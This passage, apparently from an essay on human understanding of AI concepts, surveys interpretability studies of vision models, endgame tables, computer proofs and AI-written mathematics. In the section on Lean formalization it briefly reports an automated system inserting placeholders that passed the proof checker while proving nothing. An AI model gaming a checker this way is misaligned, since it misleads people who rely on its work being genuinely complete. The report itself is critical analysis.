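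Judging understanding by prediction can also be too generous, because someone who worked through a model's calculations by hand would predict any feature perfectly without understanding it. Researchers therefore need to withhold the weights or limit the time. Even then, a low score shows only that a person did not learn the concept from the material they were given.

### Choosing between two pictures

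Image networks are convenient for these tests because people can take in a picture at a glance. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people understood units in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. A unit here is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture. Participants saw reference pictures that activated a unit very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and picked the one they thought would activate the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

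The ten participants were right 92% of the time when the reference pictures were photographs, and 82% of the time when the pictures were synthetic images, which a computer had adjusted step by step to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Without reference pictures, accuracy was close to 50%. In a second experiment with 23 people, those with experience of image networks did no better than those without, so the task seems to depend on an ordinary ability to see what pictures have in common.

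Borowski and colleagues chose extreme photographs to make the task as easy as possible, so 92% is close to the best people could do with these explanations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave the same kind of test to more than 1,900 people online, who answered over 130,000 questions about 767 units in nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and ImageNet accuracies from about 60% to 85%. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all of them. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were slightly harder.

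They then gave people a harder version of the task for two of the networks. The reference pictures stayed the same, but the new photographs came from slightly less extreme parts of the unit's range, such as the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. People had learned to recognise the most striking cases but not much about the others. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in labels that researchers check only against top examples. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, so the harder photographs probably did not trigger a separate kind of behaviour.

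### Right answers from the wrong clues

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different problem with these tests. In one trial, the pictures that activated the unit least made it obvious that the unit didn't detect corn. A participant could rule out the new photograph of corn and pick the other one without knowing what the unit did detect.

Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps by repeating the test on two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They kept the pictures that activated each unit least, but replaced those that activated it most with pictures from the middle of the ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000. The middle pictures carry almost no information about what the unit responds to, so people who relied on understanding the unit should have scored 50%.

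| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the original test | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative pictures | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points gained from informative pictures | 23 | About 26 |
| Gain as a share of the largest possible gain | About 57% | About 57% |

Both control scores were significantly above chance, with 62 participants for ResNet-50 and 46 for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had looked more interpretable in the original test, but Colin and colleagues subtract the control scores and conclude that the ranking reverses. That conclusion depends on the method of correction. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its control score and ViT-B/32 about 46, and each gained about 57% of its maximum. It is safer to conclude that the original three-point difference doesn't show which network is easier to interpret. Control scores could also differ among the other seven networks, which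 casts some doubt on comparisons among them.

Knowing that a unit doesn't respond to corn is arguably a small amount of understanding, but it would be nearly useless to someone who wanted to learn from the network or check what it was doing.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tests that have no wrong picture to rule out, and used them to compare six vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into small squares and process the squares together. Two are supervised models, which learned from images that people had labelled. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets so that others can adapt them to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. Of the two supervised models, ViT-B is the same size as the foundation models and ViT-S is smaller.

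The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each model. They took 559 photographs from a wide range of categories and selected the three features that mattered most to each model's classification of each photograph, which gave them nearly 5,900 distinct features. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated it, heatmaps showing where in each photograph it fired, and a synthetic image. After excluding people who failed attention and comprehension checks, the researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

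In the pointing task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought the feature would fire. Let p be the share of the photograph where the activation is no higher than at the clicked point, and let m be the same share for the photograph's average activation. The score is then:

- 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), if p is at least m
- 0.5 × p/m, if p is below m

A click on a point with average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest point scores 1. If a feature fires only on a bird's beak, so that 90% of the photograph has below-average activation, a click on a point with stronger activation than 95% of the photograph would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05/0.1, or 0.75.

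In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues used a version of CLIP to score each description's plausibility, meaning how well it matched the parts of the nine photographs where the feature fired most strongly. They used a language model to score agreement, meaning how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

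The typical scores, with pointing scores multiplied by 100, were:

| Model | Learned from | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
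| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on pointing, plausibility and agreement, by modest but statistically significant amounts. People still understood something about the features of every model. A description of an unrelated feature would score about 0.19 on plausibility, and even SigLIP's margin over that chance level was about three quarters of ViT-B's.

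The researchers checked whether their technical choices could explain the result. When they retrained each autoencoder from a different random start, only about half of the features for CLIP and DINOv3 reappeared. But using only those features changed no model's pointing score by more than 3.3 points, and the supervised models stayed ahead. The researchers also tried six other models as judges of the descriptions, and ViT-B still came first among the five models of its size, with SigLIP last. When they made the heatmaps by a different method, ViT-B remained the best at pointing, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4.

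Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at pointing to its features and agreed least about what those features were. Across the six models, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). Asking people whether they understand a feature is therefore a poor substitute for testing them. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that people readily see patterns in a feature's top examples, and seeing a pattern probably feels much like understanding.

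### What goes with readable features

Colin and colleagues compared the three scores with the models' performance on three visual tasks: classifying photographs, marking which kind of object each part of a photograph belongs to, and telling which parts belong to the same object. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and they conclude that a model's capability is a poor predictor of whether people can interpret its features.

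Six models are too few to support such a strong conclusion. With six, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations ranged from −0.48 to −0.77 for the first two tasks and were close to zero for the third. These results are compatible with no relationship, but also with a fairly strong tendency for better models to be harder to interpret.

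Locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the picture, was a much better predictor. The researchers measured it with the Hoyer index, which is 0 if a feature is equally active everywhere and 1 if it is active at a single point. For a picture with n points, the index is

H = (√n − S/R)/(√n − 1)

where S is the sum of the activations and R is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a picture with only four points, activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give S = 2 and R = 1.41, so H is about 0.59. Across the six models, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

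The likely reason is that a feature that fires on a beak gives people something definite to look at, while one that fires across half the picture leaves them to guess what the active parts have in common. The scoring formula does not seem to be responsible, since it puts local features at a disadvantage, if anything. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level for pointing, but under their formula a random click would average 0.75 − 0.5m, where m is the position of the feature's average within its range, from 0 to 1. That is 0.5 for a feature whose average falls in the middle of its range, but only 0.3 for the beak feature.

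A low pointing score is weak evidence that a concept is unfamiliar, because a feature that is hard to point to could still track an ordinary concept, such as fog or a room lit by candles. Developers may also be able to raise the scores through training. DINOv3's training is designed to encourage local features, and its pointing score was 8.6 points higher than DINOv2's.

Features were also easier to interpret in models that more closely matched people's judgements of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Colin and colleagues found that the closeness of this match correlated with the three interpretability scores at 0.84 or 0.85 on one set of human judgements. On another set, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant. How closely models matched people's judgements of finer similarities, such as those between two species of butterfly, had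 no clear relationship with any score. This makes sense if people recognise a feature mainly by its broad category.

The link with broad similarity is less secure than the link with locality. The main analysis includes 27 correlations on the same six models, so one or two would probably be significant at the 5% level by chance. The correlation of 0.99 with locality is unlikely to be one of them, but the correlation of 0.84 with broad similarity could be. Colin and colleagues also say that six models are too few to separate properties that tend to occur together.

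Automated scoring of descriptions is less reliable for unfamiliar concepts. If the photographs that activate a feature all contain dogs, "a dog" will score fairly well, even if the feature tracks some subtler property that those dogs share. Someone who grasped an unfamiliar concept might also describe it in words that CLIP could not match to the photographs. The plausibility score therefore can't reliably show whether a person has understood an unnamed concept or settled for the nearest familiar description. Colin and colleagues accept that the scorer is imperfect, but say that the models under study can't reliably judge a description themselves.

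The pointing task doesn't have this problem, but people might do well on it without understanding the feature. The researchers chose features that mattered to how the model classified a photograph, and these probably often fire on the photograph's main object. Someone who ignored the explanation and clicked on whatever stood out might score well above 0.5. Showing people an explanation of the wrong feature would reveal how much clicking this way helps, but Colin and colleagues do not report such a control for their own tasks. They also studied only the last layer of each model, so results might differ for features in earlier layers.

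### A first look at Olah's curve

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may perform so well partly because they have developed "superhuman" features, which are effective but hard for people to make sense of. That would fit the last stage of Olah's curve, in which stronger models become harder to understand.

Their data give this idea only limited support. Among the supervised models, people were better at pointing to the features of the larger one. DINOv3 is one of the most capable models in the study and one of the easier foundation models to interpret. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so comparing them doesn't cleanly test what happens as one kind of model gets stronger. Zimmermann and colleagues compared a wider range of networks and found neither the curve's earlier rise nor a clear fall.

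Both studies also measured how well people understand a feature at first sight. Participants in Colin and colleagues' experiments spent 10 to 13 minutes on the whole study, so they had little time for each feature. Olah expected stronger models to have concepts that people could master, but only with more and more work. A feature might score badly after a minute and well after a day of lessons, in which case its concept would only have lacked a name. Testing his prediction would require teaching people the concepts first.

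### Teaching a concept and testing it

Kim and colleagues propose that language models could do the teaching. The model would talk with a person, keep track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and decide what to explain next. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that people learn most from tasks that are slightly too hard to do alone but possible with guidance.

One hypothetical example is a concept from a superhuman chess program. A teacher would give a player examples of the concept and set quizzes to find gaps in the player's understanding. The player would then predict whether the concept applied to new positions. A simpler case is a model that prefers flowery writing. A person who has learned this from talking to the model should be able to predict which new responses it will rate highly.

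The answers to such a quiz come from the model's behaviour rather than its descriptions of itself, because models often can't explain their own behaviour correctly. For example, Claude described the school method of addition but used another one. A student who believed that description would fail a quiz about the model's actual method. Kim and colleagues recognise this limit, and hope that a person's questions could help both the person and the model work out the truth.

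When the correct value of a concept can't be looked up, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring whether the person gets better at the task the concept is for, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up. This measure is less direct, because the player could improve through practice or by copying moves without understanding the idea behind them.

The best-known attempt to teach a model's concepts to people used this kind of measure. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new chess concepts in the internal representations of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They taught these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, using positions paired with AlphaZero's solutions. After the lessons, all four were better at solving positions that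 illustrated the concepts. This is good evidence that the strongest players can learn some of what a superhuman program knows. But if each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by luck one time in 16, and practice alone might have helped. The method also selected concepts that could be taught, so the result doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary.

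A larger study could compare people who received the lessons with others who spent the same time on unrelated positions, and test both groups again weeks later. It would be expensive, and Kim and colleagues note that learners' backgrounds differ so much that results would be hard to reproduce. They suggest using language models as stand-in students. This could help researchers improve the lessons cheaply, but it would not show whether people can learn a concept, since a model might easily learn something no person could.

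Testing people repeatedly during teaching could also help researchers tell what kind of concept it is. Suppose a group starts at 60% on a quiz where guessing scores 50%. If lessons raise their score to 95% and they score as well on unusual cases, the concept was unnamed. If they stall at 80% but reach 95% when they can consult notes, it is probably oversized. If nothing raises their score above 80%, the concept might be closed, but a poor teacher or badly chosen examples could produce the same result.

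## Computer proofs and chess endgame tables that no one can take in

Since the 1970s, computers have produced knowledge that people can check but not take in. They have worked out perfect play in certain chess endings and proved mathematical theorems by going through more cases than anyone could read. Most of these results are oversized concepts, meaning that people can follow the parts but nobody can hold the whole in mind. The difficulty doesn't come from an alien way of thinking, because the programs followed fixed rules and learned nothing.

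### Working backwards from checkmate

An ending is the last part of a chess game, when few pieces remain. An endgame table lists every position that can arise with a particular set of pieces, along with the result of perfect play and how many moves it takes. A program builds the table backwards:

1. List every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with each player to move.
2. Mark each position where the player to move is already in checkmate as lost.
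3. Mark a position as won if the player to move has at least one move that leaves the opponent in a lost position.
4. Mark a position as lost if every available move leaves the opponent in a won position.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

The procedure is easier to follow in a simpler game. Two players take turns removing one, three or four counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces an empty pile has lost, and the other entries follow from that one:

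| Counters left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | Loses | Wins | Loses | Wins | Wins | Wins | Wins | Loses | Wins | Loses |

With seven counters, for example, a player can leave six, four or three, and the opponent wins from all of them.

The British AI researcher Donald Michie (1985), in *Human Window on the World*, describes how Kenneth Thompson of Bell Labs built an endgame table for king and queen against king and rook, which has about four million positions. A player who always follows such a table never throws away a win and, when losing, holds out for as long as possible. This is guaranteed only if the program that built the table was correct. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, say that the only known way to validate a table is to build another from scratch and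 compare the two.

Chess masters can normally win with the queen against any human opponent. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried to win against Thompson's table. According to Michie, quoted in van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, they failed "in spite of many renewed attempts". They then wanted to know the ideas behind the defence, but neither the program nor Thompson could explain them.

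The table contains no such ideas. If the defender's three possible moves lose in 21, 24 and 26 moves, the program plays the third, however odd it seems, and looks up the new position on its next turn. Human defenders usually keep the rook beside the king, because a queen can often attack a distant rook and the king at the same time. The program moves the rook away whenever that delays defeat. A master who has learned to beat the usual defence has no plan for this one and will not find one by looking for the purpose of each move.

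People could learn to beat Thompson's program, however. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could do so from a position that perfect play wins in 31 moves. He failed within 50, the usual limit under the rules of chess. He studied the ending, tried again from another position and captured the rook on the 50th move. His imperfect grasp of the ending was just good enough to win, though he had not memorised four million entries and still took far longer than necessary.

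### The human window

Michie wanted to know what form a program's knowledge must take for people to use it. A learning program is supposed to make information more accurate, more plentiful or cheaper to deliver. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) added that the information should also be intelligible to the user.

Programs that play chess endings can store more in order to calculate less. The table is one extreme, storing a great deal and calculating little. The other extreme is a program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every sequence of moves to the end of the game. People can understand this program easily, but nobody could do its calculations at the board. Anyone could look up moves in a printed copy of the table, but the table doesn't include the reasons for them. Michie's human window is the range between these extremes in which people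 can both understand a method and carry it out.

The counter game has a method inside the window. The losing piles are those that leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 7, so a player should always try to leave the opponent one of these:

| Method | What a player with 40 counters does | Can a person understand it? | Can a person use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search from the rules | Considers about 120 million ways the game could go | Yes | No |
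| Complete table | Looks up 39, 37 and 36 | Not from the entries alone | Yes, with the table at hand |
| Remainder rule | Takes three, because 37 leaves a remainder of 2 | Yes | Yes |

Anyone can verify the rule by trying the seven possible remainders. It replaces a table of any length, but only because the pattern in this game repeats.

Queen against rook has no rule that short. According to van Emden and Vellino, a chess expert can divide the ending into stages with goals such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. A program then needs only a few simple tests to decide which stage the game is in, and a shallow search to reach the next goal. They argue that such programs belong inside the window.

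Michie cared about the window because he thought people could not supervise a program whose workings fell outside it. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept the operators to override the computer if it went wrong. The operators could not understand how the mill ran and were tempted to intervene when it was running well. Once they had learned not to, they also failed to intervene when they should have.

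### An expert against the table

Michie and his colleagues then looked for an ending that might have no human window. They chose two bishops against a knight. The table for this ending has about 121 million entries, 30 times as many as the table for queen against rook. Specialists had believed the player with the knight could draw by setting up a particular defensive position. Thompson's table showed in 1983 that the bishops win even against that defence, although the win can take up to 66 moves.

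John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending at length, and the researchers later tested him. He had mastered at least part of it, but not all. This suggests that the ending is an oversized concept, but the evidence comes from one person, who could consult the table but had no teacher. By contrast, the AlphaZero researchers taught grandmasters only concepts that they had selected as teachable.

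Partial mastery may be enough against a human opponent. In The Spectator's *Brace of bishops*, a columnist recalls winning this ending in 1975, when theorists considered it a draw. He had no idea of the correct strategy, but he tried to crowd his opponent's king and knight into a corner and captured the knight after 25 moves.

Michie and Hayes-Michie moved on to queen against two bishops, which they considered even harder. They sent 13 grandmasters a winning line of maximum length and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to use their comments publicly. The researchers thought the problem had awed the grandmasters, but there could be other reasons so few replied.

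They hoped that programs could eventually invent concepts for such endings and teach them to people. Their first trial was deliberately easy. A user gave a program called CIGOL two positions that were illegal because the kings stood on touching squares. In one the kings were on the fourth and fifth rows, and in the other on the fifth and sixth. CIGOL first proposed that the kings' columns made the positions illegal, and the user rejected this. It then proposed a new relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, which the user named "adjacent". People already knew this concept, so the trial is no evidence that a program could invent and teach one for an ending that defeats experts.

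### Three proofs by exhaustion

Mathematicians had their own encounter with unsurveyable results in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their argument has an outline that people can follow:

1. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest one.
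2. That map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a certain list.
3. For every arrangement on the list, one can shrink the map, colour the smaller map with four colours, and adapt the colouring to the original.
4. So the smallest map that needs five colours needs only four, which is a contradiction.

The list had well over a thousand arrangements, and a computer needed more than a thousand hours to check step 3. Appel and Haken did much of step 2 by hand, over hundreds of pages. A reader later found the best-known mistake in that handwork, and Appel and Haken repaired it. In the 1990s four other mathematicians cut the list to 633 arrangements, but a computer still has to check them.

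The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than the usual pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined about 250 pages of argument with some three gigabytes of programs and data. Twelve referees worked on it for several years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to rewrite the proof for proof assistants, which are programs that accept an argument only if every step follows from stated rules.

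In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek published a proof about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of two add up to the square of the third. They showed that one can colour each number from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The full proof takes up 200 terabytes. Reading it without a break would take about 127,000 years, at 3,000 characters to a page and a page a minute.

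A person can follow a small part of this result. Seven of the triples up to 7,825 include that number, and the other two numbers in each form a pair, such as 625 and 7,800 or 5,180 and 5,865. A successful colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 could be extended by making 7,825 red if none of the seven pairs were all red, or blue if none were all blue. No successful colouring can be extended, so each one must contain both an all-red pair and an all-blue pair. The 200-terabyte proof shows this by ruling out every alternative, and nobody knows any other reason why it is true.

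Perhaps somebody will find a short reason. Kurt Gödel showed that in any reasonably powerful system of mathematics, some theorems that are short to state have only extremely long proofs. Nobody has shown that the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture or this theorem is one of them.

### Whether an unsurveyable proof is a different kind of evidence

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that Appel and Haken had changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. A mathematician can look over a traditional proof and be convinced by it. Nobody can look over the computer's part of the four-colour proof, so people rely on the machine and the program, which they trust from experience. Tymoczko concluded that we know the theorem partly by a kind of experiment. He compared the computer to an imaginary Martian genius named Simon,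 whose fellow mathematicians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that being able to survey a proof helps people tell whether it is a proof, but is not part of what makes it one. In his view, a computer extends the mathematician's ability to check. Other critics pointed out that proofs done by hand also depend on experience. Someone who does a long calculation on paper trusts that the ink has not changed and that they copied each line correctly.

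The critics are right that the difference is one of degree, and proof assistants have since made it smaller. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof in the proof assistant Coq. Readers still have to trust that the theorem's formal statement means what it appears to mean and that a small, much-used checker works, but they no longer have to trust the special programs that earlier proofs relied on. Tymoczko could still call this trust empirical, but it is probably safer than trusting a referee who has read several hundred pages of cases.

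Better checking doesn't make a proof easier to understand, however. The four-colour theorem became more certain in 2005, but the list of cases in its proof stayed the same length. William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of his time, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the dispute over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness, and that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true. He thought mathematicians succeed when they help people think about mathematics more clearly, and that theorems are a means to that.

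Thurston was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had argued the year before that intuition without full proofs does damage. They used his work as an example, complaining that he had announced a major theorem without publishing enough for others to build on. Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician who lists his computer as a co-author, objects for a different reason. He thinks insisting on proofs people can understand limits mathematics to what is easy enough for people.

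Which side is right depends on what someone wants the proof for. A correct answer with an unreadable proof is enough for an engineer who needs to know whether a design can fail, but usually not for a mathematician who wants to know what to try next. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples settles the question for two colours, but it offers no method for finding out whether all the positive whole numbers can be coloured with three colours without a single-coloured triple, which is still an open question.

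### Proofs written by AI models

Proofs from AI models are different because they tend to use ideas rather than exhaustive lists of cases. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had proposed an upper limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the model constructed arrangements that exceed it. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes how the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a field developed for quite different purposes.

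On the same day, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument and put it into terms other mathematicians could use. They said experts had needed to discuss, simplify and improve the proof before the field could absorb it. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the leading journal in mathematics without hesitation. In this case, a few experts with the right background were able to understand the proof.

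Park also describes attempts to write this proof in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. In one, an automated system filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. Another team completed a version that assumed two deep theorems from number theory without proving them. A proof assistant guarantees that a conclusion follows from what someone has written down, but people who understand the subject still have to read the statement and the assumptions.

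On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT's most powerful mode, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in computer science. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on how to publish the manuscripts but has not endorsed them.

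The checking is far from complete. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and revised 14 more. These corrections are weak evidence of the overall error rate, because OpenAI found the problems in its own audit and few outsiders had yet had time to look.

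Some manuscripts are also hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. This is one expert's reaction to one paper. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups, and that people edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that future releases should include better explanations and that OpenAI plans workshops on understanding the results.

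Thurston's experience suggests that people's understanding may not catch up with new results on its own. Early in his career he proved theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, faster than others could absorb them. He recalled that people left the field within a few years, partly because they thought he would leave little to prove and partly because his papers assumed a background that few readers had. Hundreds of AI results arriving at once could drive people out of several fields in the same way, even if all the results are correct.

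### What defeats people in each case

Browne, a strong player, learned enough of the queen's winning method to win, which suggests that much of it was a concept people could learn but had not named. It seems that no one can fully grasp the endgame of two bishops against a knight, but that an expert can understand it roughly. People understand the plan of the four-colour and Kepler proofs, but the proofs have too many cases for anyone to take in. The proof about Pythagorean triples has hardly any plan beyond dividing up the possibilities and excluding them all.

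The October manuscript was a research paper, not a list of a trillion cases, so its size is probably not why its reader could not understand it. The proof could have been wrong, badly written, or correct but dependent on ideas he had not met. Mathematicians could find out which by trying to rewrite it, as the nine did with the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. If they produce a clear version, the original only needed a better explanation.

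None of these results is evidence of a concept that people could never grasp. A Lean proof consists of small steps in a logic that people designed, and a person can follow any one of them, just as a person can check any one entry in an endgame table from the entries it depends on. The steps might still follow an organising idea that no person could grasp, but a successful check is no evidence either way, because a proof checker would accept the proof with or without such an idea.

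## How people came to grasp counterintuitive science

People have often worked for decades, even centuries, with symbols and rules that gave right answers before anyone could explain what they meant. A mathematician who cannot follow a machine's proof may likewise be missing an idea that later students will find ordinary. If this history is a good guide, people may need only time and teaching to understand many of the concepts in AI models that baffle them now.

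### Numbers less than nothing

Carey (2004), a developmental psychologist, writes that early in the history of mathematics the concept of number included only the positive whole numbers. Zero, fractions and negative numbers came later. Chinese mathematicians were calculating with negative numbers about two thousand years ago, and in 628 the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta gave rules for them, treating them as debts. In seventeenth-century France, Antoine Arnauld still found them paradoxical. He objected that because −1 divided by 1 equals 1 divided by −1, the ratio of a smaller number to a larger one would equal the ratio of the larger to the smaller.

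In 1685 the English mathematician John Wallis illustrated negative numbers with a man who walks five yards forward and eight back, ending at −3, three yards behind his starting point. On such a line, −1 and 1 are equally far from zero in opposite directions. Both of Arnauld's ratios then represent a reversal of direction, which resolves the paradox.

No number on that line gives −1 when multiplied by itself. In 1545 the Italian mathematician Girolamo Cardano looked for two numbers that add up to 10 and have a product of 40, and arrived at 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15. The arithmetic works if one follows the usual rules, but he thought the result useless. Rafael Bombelli found a use for such numbers in 1572. Mathematicians already had a formula for equations of the form x³ = px + q:

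x = ∛(q/2 + √D) + ∛(q/2 − √D), where D = (q/2)² − (p/3)³

For x³ = 15x + 4, it is easy to check that 4 is a solution, since 64 = 60 + 4. But D is 4 − 125, or −121, so the formula requires the square root of a negative number. Bombelli carried on as if √−1 were an ordinary quantity whose square is −1:

1. √−121 is 11√−1, so he needed the cube roots of 2 + 11√−1 and 2 − 11√−1.
2. Multiplying out (2 + √−1)³ gives 8 + 12√−1 − 6 − √−1, which is 2 + 11√−1.
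3. The cube roots are therefore 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1.
4. When he added them, the √−1 terms cancelled and left 4.

Mathematicians kept using the symbol √−1 for more than two centuries because it led to correct answers, though they did not agree on what it stood for. In 1797 the surveyor Caspar Wessel presented a geometric picture, which Jean-Robert Argand found independently and Carl Friedrich Gauss made widely known in 1831. In this picture, the number a + b√−1 is the point a steps to the right of zero and b steps up, and multiplying by √−1 turns a point a quarter of the way around zero. Two quarter turns take 1 to −1, so the square of √−1 is −1.

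The picture also lets people predict results. Multiplying two of these numbers adds their angles, and 2 + √−1 lies about 27 degrees above the horizontal, so its cube must lie at about 80 degrees, as 2 + 11√−1 does. Bombelli got the right answer with symbols alone, but he had no way to expect it. Engineering students now learn both the symbols and the picture in a few weeks.

### Calculating with quantum mechanics

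Physicists developed a reliable theory of atoms much faster, but they still disagree about what it means. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg proposed describing an atom with tables of numbers and giving up the idea that an electron follows a path. Wolfgang Pauli soon used this method to work out the energy levels of hydrogen, but the algebra was long and difficult. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger derived the same levels from a wave equation. Physicists already knew how waves behave on strings and in water, and most found his version easier to use.

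Worked problems helped people extend what they knew about familiar waves to electrons. Suppose an electron sits between two walls. Its wave has to fit between them, like the wave on a guitar string, so its longest possible wavelength is twice the gap. Halving the gap halves that wavelength, which doubles the electron's momentum and quadruples its lowest energy. A physicist who has done this problem can predict that smaller crystals of certain materials will glow bluer, because blue light carries more energy than red. Makers of some display screens use this effect to choose colours.

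The philosopher of science Henk de Regt uses this kind of skill as his criterion of understanding. He argues that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. His example is a gas in a sealed container. Anyone who thinks of the gas as moving molecules can see that heating it will make the molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. Because the criterion depends on people's skills, a theory can be intelligible to one generation and not to another. Someone who only works through a neural network's arithmetic by hand would not meet the criterion.

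By this standard, physicists understand a good deal of quantum mechanics. But the picture of a wave on a string has limits. The wave for one electron spreads through ordinary three-dimensional space, but the wave for two needs six dimensions. Physicists also disagree about what the wave is. Some treat it as a tool for predicting measurements, some think every possible outcome happens in its own branch of the world, and others think the wave guides particles that always have definite positions. Richard Feynman, one of the theory's leading experts, told an audience in 1964 that nobody understood quantum mechanics.

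He evidently meant something more demanding by "understanding" than de Regt does. If people came to use a model's concept as well as physicists use quantum mechanics, they could predict its consequences, build things with it and teach it to students, but they might still be unable to agree on what it referred to. Using the concept that well would be enough for many purposes.

### Placeholder symbols

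Psychologists have studied how people can learn a concept that they can't define using the concepts they already have. Jerry Fodor once thought this was impossible, and that nearly every concept with its own word must be innate. If he was right, people could learn new concepts only by combining innate ones.

Carey (2011) argues in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* that people can use symbols to acquire new concepts, a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after W. V. O. Quine. A learner first picks up a set of placeholder symbols, which get most of their meaning from their relations to one another. The learner then gives the symbols content by matching them with things they already know about, through analogies, thought experiments and extreme cases.

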